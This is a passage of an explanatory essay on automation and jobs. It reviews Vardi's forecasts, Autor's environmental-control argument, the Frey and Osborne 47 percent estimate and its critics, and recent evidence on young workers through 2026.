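Brynjolfsson and McAfee became more hopeful about policy. In 2012, McAfee doubted that quick fixes, or even deeper changes to education and entrepreneurship, would reverse the decoupling. By 2015 he was recommending five things to Bernstein and Raman: better schools, better infrastructure, more new businesses, more immigration and more public money for basic research. Brynjolfsson was confident that digital technology would bring more wealth and less drudgery, but not that everyone would share in the gains. In a television interview, *Are robots outsmarting us?* (2014), he had called it "Possible, but not necessary" that technology would leave even a majority of people worse off.

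Vardi agreed about the wealth but worried about how long adjustment would take. In the Oxford article, he estimated that societies took at least 200 years to adapt fully to the industrial revolution, reasoning that the modern welfare state appeared only after the Second World War. Adapting to intelligent machines within a few decades would be much harder.

In November 2016, just before the American presidential election, Vardi returned to offshoring in *Globalization, Computing, and Their Political Impact*. His 2006 report had found no real reason to believe that computing jobs were leaving rich countries, and he maintained that events had confirmed this. But he conceded that the report looked only at his own industry, and that a broader study might have been less reassuring. He now argued that globalization put American manufacturers under intense pressure, and that they survived by replacing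 workers with technology. This is a better account than the one in his February 2015 column, which discussed only technology. It also fits Houseman's point that nobody can neatly separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

Vardi illustrated the worldwide picture with the economist Branko Milanovic's "elephant curve", a graph of income growth from the world's poorest people to its richest in the two decades before 2008. Incomes rose strongly in emerging economies and at the very top, but stagnated for the working and middle classes of rich countries. Vardi thought economic grievances had largely driven the Brexit vote and the rise of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and that professionals, including most computer scientists, had been somewhat oblivious to them. He wrote that "technology is not destiny", much as Brynjolfsson had a year earlier, and told his colleagues they had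 a social responsibility beyond their technical work.

He acted on this by organizing a one-day summit in Washington on December 12, 2017, to bring technologists and social scientists together with policymakers. The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $69,000 for it. In *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*, the institute's Revathi Kumar lists its six themes:

- education and training
- community impact
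- job polarization
- contingent labor, meaning freelance and short-term work
- shared prosperity
- economic concentration

Several of these go beyond national averages like McAfee's. Under community impact, Kumar notes that driving accounts for up to 9 percent of jobs in parts of the Bronx and Queens, so self-driving vehicles could devastate some neighborhoods while barely affecting others. Under job polarization, she contrasts factory jobs that paid $25 an hour plus benefits with the service jobs that many displaced workers had to accept, often at $12 an hour without benefits.

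Vardi argued that the leading technology companies create relatively few jobs. Detroit's three largest companies had 1.2 million workers in 1990 and were worth $65 billion, or about $54,000 per worker. In 2016, Silicon Valley's three largest had 190,000 workers and were worth $1.5 trillion, or nearly $8 million per worker. The comparison leaves out the people who make a living selling through these companies' platforms or writing software for them, and many of those people do contingent work.

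## How far automation will go: Polanyi's paradox, Frey and Osborne, and Vardi's forecasts

Most of the work that computers had taken over by 2015 was routine. Vardi's long-run forecast concerned the remaining work, so it depended on whether machines could overcome Polanyi's paradox by acquiring skills that people cannot put into rules.

### Simpler surroundings or learning machines

Autor granted that computers had recently moved into work that had seemed beyond them, such as driving and reading legal documents. But he thought engineers often did this by simplifying the machine's surroundings, which he called environmental control. Robots install windshields on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but replacing a broken windshield still takes a technician because no two repairs are quite alike. Warehouse robots from Kiva Systems, a company Amazon bought in 2012,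 only carried shelves across a level floor, and people handled all the goods.

Autor put Google's self-driving car in the same group, likening it to "a train running on invisible tracks". The car compared its sensor readings with maps that people had painstakingly prepared, and it called on its human operator when it met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic.

The alternative is machine learning. A programmer who tries to define a chair by its legs, seat and back will miss some chairs and include some tables. A learning program uses a huge number of labeled pictures to find which features are statistically associated with the label. Autor found the results uneven. Watson won at Jeopardy!, but during the match it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". More fundamentally, he suspected that machines would have difficulty learning what things are for from pictures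 alone, however many they were given. A chair is made for sitting on, and people can tell that a traffic cone would be an uncomfortable seat by thinking about the human body.

Vardi replied in the May 2016 issue of Communications of the ACM, two months after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go has far too many possible positions for the brute-force search that had worked in chess. AlphaGo used a neural network to pick out the moves worth examining. It developed this "intuition" by playing many games against itself, so nobody had to state the rules of good play. Vardi concluded that machine learning provides a way around Polanyi's paradox. He expected driving, Polanyi's own example of a skill that nobody can learn from theory, to be automated within a decade.

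He was right that a machine can pick up know-how that no expert can spell out. But Go is about as controlled as an environment can be. The rules never change and a computer can tell who won, so a program can play millions of practice games and score every one. A car cannot practice on real pedestrians, and good driving is harder to score than a board game. Even in Go, the learning had gaps. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne recount how an amateur, with a computer's help, convincingly beat a Go program with tactics that were not in its training.

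### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had tried to estimate how many jobs were within reach of machines. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they dropped the assumption that computers can do only routine tasks. Given enough data, they argued, machines could do almost anything except where they ran into one of three bottlenecks: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creativity, and social intelligence. Their method had four steps:

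1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They chose the occupations they felt surest about.
2. From O\*NET, a US government database that describes jobs in detail, they took nine ratings for each occupation, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.
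3. They trained a classifier on the 70 labels and applied it to 702 occupations. The classifier turns the nine ratings into a score *f*, and the score into a probability, *P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*)). A score of 0 gives 50 percent, and a score of 2 gives 88 percent.
4. They added up the jobs in occupations with a probability above 70 percent. These made up 47 percent of American employment in 2010. Another 19 percent fell between 30 and 70 percent, and 33 percent fell below.

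To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and used it to predict the rest, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about nine times in ten. This shows that the labels fitted the ratings consistently, but not that the labels were right. If all the experts were wrong about the same thing, the classifier would learn their mistake. For this reason, the American Action Forum, a think tank, objects that choosing occupations on which everyone agrees does not remove bias.

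The prediction for waiters shows how hard the results are to check. The experts had labeled the job safe from automation, but the classifier gave it a 94 percent chance of being automated. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, said the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved the classifier right. One chain is weak evidence for such a high probability, and Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

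Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could technically take over 47 percent of jobs in "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but they did not forecast that those jobs would disappear. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and did not count new jobs. In 2018 they added that the study "wasn't even a prediction". That is fair as far as job losses go, but in the 2013 paper they did predict that machines would probably replace most transportation workers and the bulk of office support staff first, while scientists, engineers and managers would be safe for much longer.

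Frey and Osborne also expected job polarization to stop, because low-paid jobs had the highest risk scores. This is compatible with Vardi's point about the busboy, since Frey and Osborne asked only whether a machine could do the work, while Vardi also asked whether using one would be profitable.

### Why others found 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at risk, which was also the average for the 21 countries they studied. They started from Frey and Osborne's results but scored individual workers, using an international survey of what adults do at work. Frey and Osborne's method must count either all cashiers as at risk or none, for example, while Arntz and colleagues could count a cashier who only scans goods and leave out one who also advises customers. They found that many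 people in occupations rated as high-risk spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, especially dealing with others face to face.

Osborne and Frey replied that the 9 percent estimate relied too much on workers' characteristics, such as sex, education and income. It therefore rated a female taxi driver with a PhD as less likely to be automated out of her job than a man who had driven a taxi for decades, although self-driving cars would threaten both equally. They also doubted that tasks differ much from one truck driver to another. Even where tasks do differ, they argued, employers can reorganize the work to suit the machine. Farm laborers' tasks in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet nearly all of their successors came to use tractors.

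In their 2023 paper, Frey and Osborne added the example of lamplighters, whose jobs disappeared without anyone building a robot to climb lampposts. This is an example of Autor's environmental control, and it's a strong objection to judging whether a job can be automated by how people do it now. It makes the 9 percent figure look too low, but it doesn't establish that 47 percent is correct.

A 2018 study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that 14 percent of jobs had a risk of being automated above 70 percent, and another 32 percent had a risk between 50 and 70 percent. A cutoff of 50 percent would have raised the headline figure from 14 to 46 percent. There is no compelling reason to prefer either cutoff, so the headline numbers deserve less attention than they got.

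Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their own figure as a forecast of job losses. Firms adopt new technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labor elsewhere.

### The Oxford study that Vardi did cite

The 47 percent figure appears in the Future of Life Institute's profile of Vardi, where Kumar gives it in her own words. Vardi does not use it in his column, his Oxford article or his AlphaGo letter. Kumar adds that technology would have to create roughly 100 million jobs if the risk came true, but that number is too high. Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations had 138.44 million workers, and 47 percent of that is 65 million. Vardi was wary of such studies. In his June 2016 talk in New York, covered by Communications of the ACM, he said that a new one came out every month and "every study says something different".

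In the Oxford article, Vardi relied instead on a finding that only 0.5 percent of American workers in 2010 were in industries that had not existed in 2000, and he concluded that new technologies were not creating the jobs people needed. The figure comes from Berger and Frey's *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century* (2014). They compared the 2000 and 2010 editions of the Census Bureau's index of industries, which has about 22,000 titles, and found 283 new ones. After removing those that were merely reclassified or came from causes such as privatization and changing tastes, they had 71 that stemmed from new technology, including wind farms and social networking services. They then used data on 1.2 million workers to estimate the share employed in these industries. Even in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the share was only 1.8 percent.

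Berger and Frey counted only jobs in new industries, which leaves out other new work. Their count excludes a hospital's first data analyst, because hospitals are not a new industry, and restaurant jobs that exist because programmers have more money to spend. The Oxford Martin School's *Wealth creation, not job creation is impact of tech industries* (2015) blurred this distinction further by attributing just 0.5 percent of American jobs to the tech industry as a whole, although many tech workers are in industries that existed before 2000. Ten years is also a short time for an industry to grow. According to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

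Vardi's better argument for expecting a break with the past was an analogy. He imagined two horses talking in the early twentieth century, one worried about motor cars and the other sure that new kinds of horse work would turn up, as they always had. Employment for horses peaked in 1915, then fell because a horse's work came to be worth less than its feed. The same could happen to people if machines did nearly everything more cheaply than a person can live. If machines only became better at many things, people could still earn a living from the remaining work. Unlike horses, people can also vote and own machines, so they could still have an income if they lost their work.

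Others have since supplied the premise that Vardi's column lacked. Tawil summarizes the argument of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI differs from earlier technologies. In Amodei's account, those technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious things to do, such as loading and operating the machines. AI improves within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and its weaknesses keep disappearing. Tawil adds that new work is least likely to appear where demand is fixed. For example, customers will not buy more groceries because four kiosks and one attendant have replaced four cashiers.

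### Vardi's forecasts about driving

In his boldest forecast, made in February 2016, Vardi predicted that machines would be able to do almost any human job within 30 years. The Rice University press release, *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?*, mentions unemployment above 50 percent only in a question about whether the global economy could adapt to it, not as a prediction by Vardi.

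He was more specific about driving. His numbers seem to conflict:

- In May 2016 he wrote that close to 10 percent of American jobs involve operating a vehicle, and that most of these would disappear.
- In June he spoke of 4 million professional drivers and a loss of about 10 million jobs.
- The Future of Life Institute's profile has 15 million jobs that involve operating a vehicle.

The figures are consistent, since the United States had about 150 million jobs, a tenth of that is 15 million, and 10 million is a majority of 15 million. The problem is that about 11 million people drive as part of another job. A self-driving van would not replace the plumber who uses it. Vardi treated the loss of a task as the loss of a job, a mistake Arntz and colleagues had warned about that same month.

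Vardi still thought society had a moral duty to automate driving. About 1.25 million people die on the roads every year, and human error causes over 90 percent of crashes, so he estimated that automation could save more than a million lives annually. He judged that this outweighed the harm to workers, and that the remedy for that harm would be "not technical, but sociopolitical". He proposed no policy, but asked computer scientists to work with social scientists to find one.

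Vardi's argument is persuasive but incomplete. In the same letter, he suggested that the loss of millions of jobs might explain the rising death rate among middle-aged white Americans. If so, job losses from automation could also cause deaths, which he did not try to count. Still, slowing down a life-saving technology is a strange way to protect drivers when governments could compensate them directly.

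### Drivers and mathematicians in 2026

The decade Vardi forecast for solving the technical problems of automated driving ended in May 2026. As late as 2023, Frey and Osborne wrote that companies had deployed autonomous vehicles only in fairly structured places, such as harbors, mines and warehouses. According to Tawil, researchers who expect AI to spread slowly argue that reliable self-driving systems took more than two decades to develop because AI struggles with unusual cases, a problem Autor had worried about.

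Vardi has admitted that he was wrong about the order in which automation would affect occupations. In an interview with Avi Blizovsky (2026) for the Israeli science site Hayadan on October 4, 2026, he said he had thought drivers would be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last to feel the effects. Self-driving cars have come more slowly than he expected, while AI systems already help with research in mathematical fields. Doctoral students in those fields are asking what place they will have, and Vardi advises them to be flexible and agile.

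Frey and Osborne had expected the same order. They rated mathematicians as low-risk because mathematics demands so much originality. As late as 2023, they thought that language models might already be close to the limit of their abilities, and Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

Frey and Osborne's reasoning has held up better than their forecast. They wrote in 2023 that AI does best where people know what they want to optimize for. Mathematics is closer to Go than to conceptual art in this respect, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can check it line by line. Driving on public roads provides much slower feedback, and mistakes are more dangerous.

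Vardi still expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, although he fears that an investment bubble will burst first. He now declines to give a detailed forecast even for the next ten years, because he thinks people are harder to predict than machines. His 30-year forecast, which runs to 2046, looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2016, at least for work done at a computer. Tawil reports that expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, as good as or better than professionals' work on 83 percent of a set of office tasks. In the same month, the best system tested could complete only about 4 percent of a set of freelance projects that take people several days, but stronger models have come out since.

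### Who is losing work so far

If AI is already eliminating jobs, the losses should show up first among the young, because it is easier not to hire someone than to fire someone. Tawil cites a November 2025 study by Stanford researchers, who found that since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had seen a 16 percent relative decline in employment. They found no comparable decline among older workers or in occupations with little exposure to AI.

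A relative decline measures how employment in the exposed occupations changed compared with employment elsewhere, not how many jobs were lost. If employment fell by 6 percent in the exposed occupations and rose by 12 percent elsewhere, the relative decline would be 16 percent.

Tawil notes that other reputable sources dispute AI's effect on the job market. In an interview summarized by Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM technologist, Autor gives a reason for doubt: the American job market began to slow in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, and employment growth among young people has declined in every sector.

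The Stanford result is hard to dismiss, because a general slowdown would not obviously hit occupations exposed to AI harder than others. But it describes a narrower problem than the technological unemployment Vardi forecast, which has not happened. The young people who may be losing out include graduates hoping to become programmers, who should have benefited from automation according to the older theory of routine tasks.

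### Autor's hope for the middle class

In a February 2024 essay, "AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class", Autor gave a new reason for optimism. He argued that expertise earns high pay when it is both necessary and scarce. Earlier computers left expert judgment to professionals, but AI could help workers with solid basic training make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. More people would then do well-paid work, and their services would cost customers less.

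Expertise loses its market value once it stops being scarce, an objection Autor acknowledges. Taxi drivers once earned money from knowing the streets, but smartphone navigation gave that knowledge to anyone with a car. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Frey and Osborne expect something similar in creative work, where professionals may face more competition and lower wages as AI makes content easier to produce.

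Whether Autor's hope comes true therefore depends on how much training people still need. If nurses can safely diagnose patients with AI but receptionists cannot, nurses will gain. If receptionists can do it too, nurses' training will add little to their pay. If AI can do it without either of them, Vardi's comparison of workers to horses fits better. AI's progress since Autor wrote his essay makes the last two cases more likely than they seemed then, though less so for work that requires hands and physical presence.

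Autor presents the good outcome as possible rather than likely, and he now talks about adjustment in terms much closer to Vardi's. He said in the interview that if a million new jobs replace a million lost ones, the people who get them are usually not the ones who lost the old jobs. He expects the pain to be more spread out than when Chinese imports wiped out the main industries of particular counties, because office jobs exist everywhere. For people who lose those jobs, he favors wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paying job.
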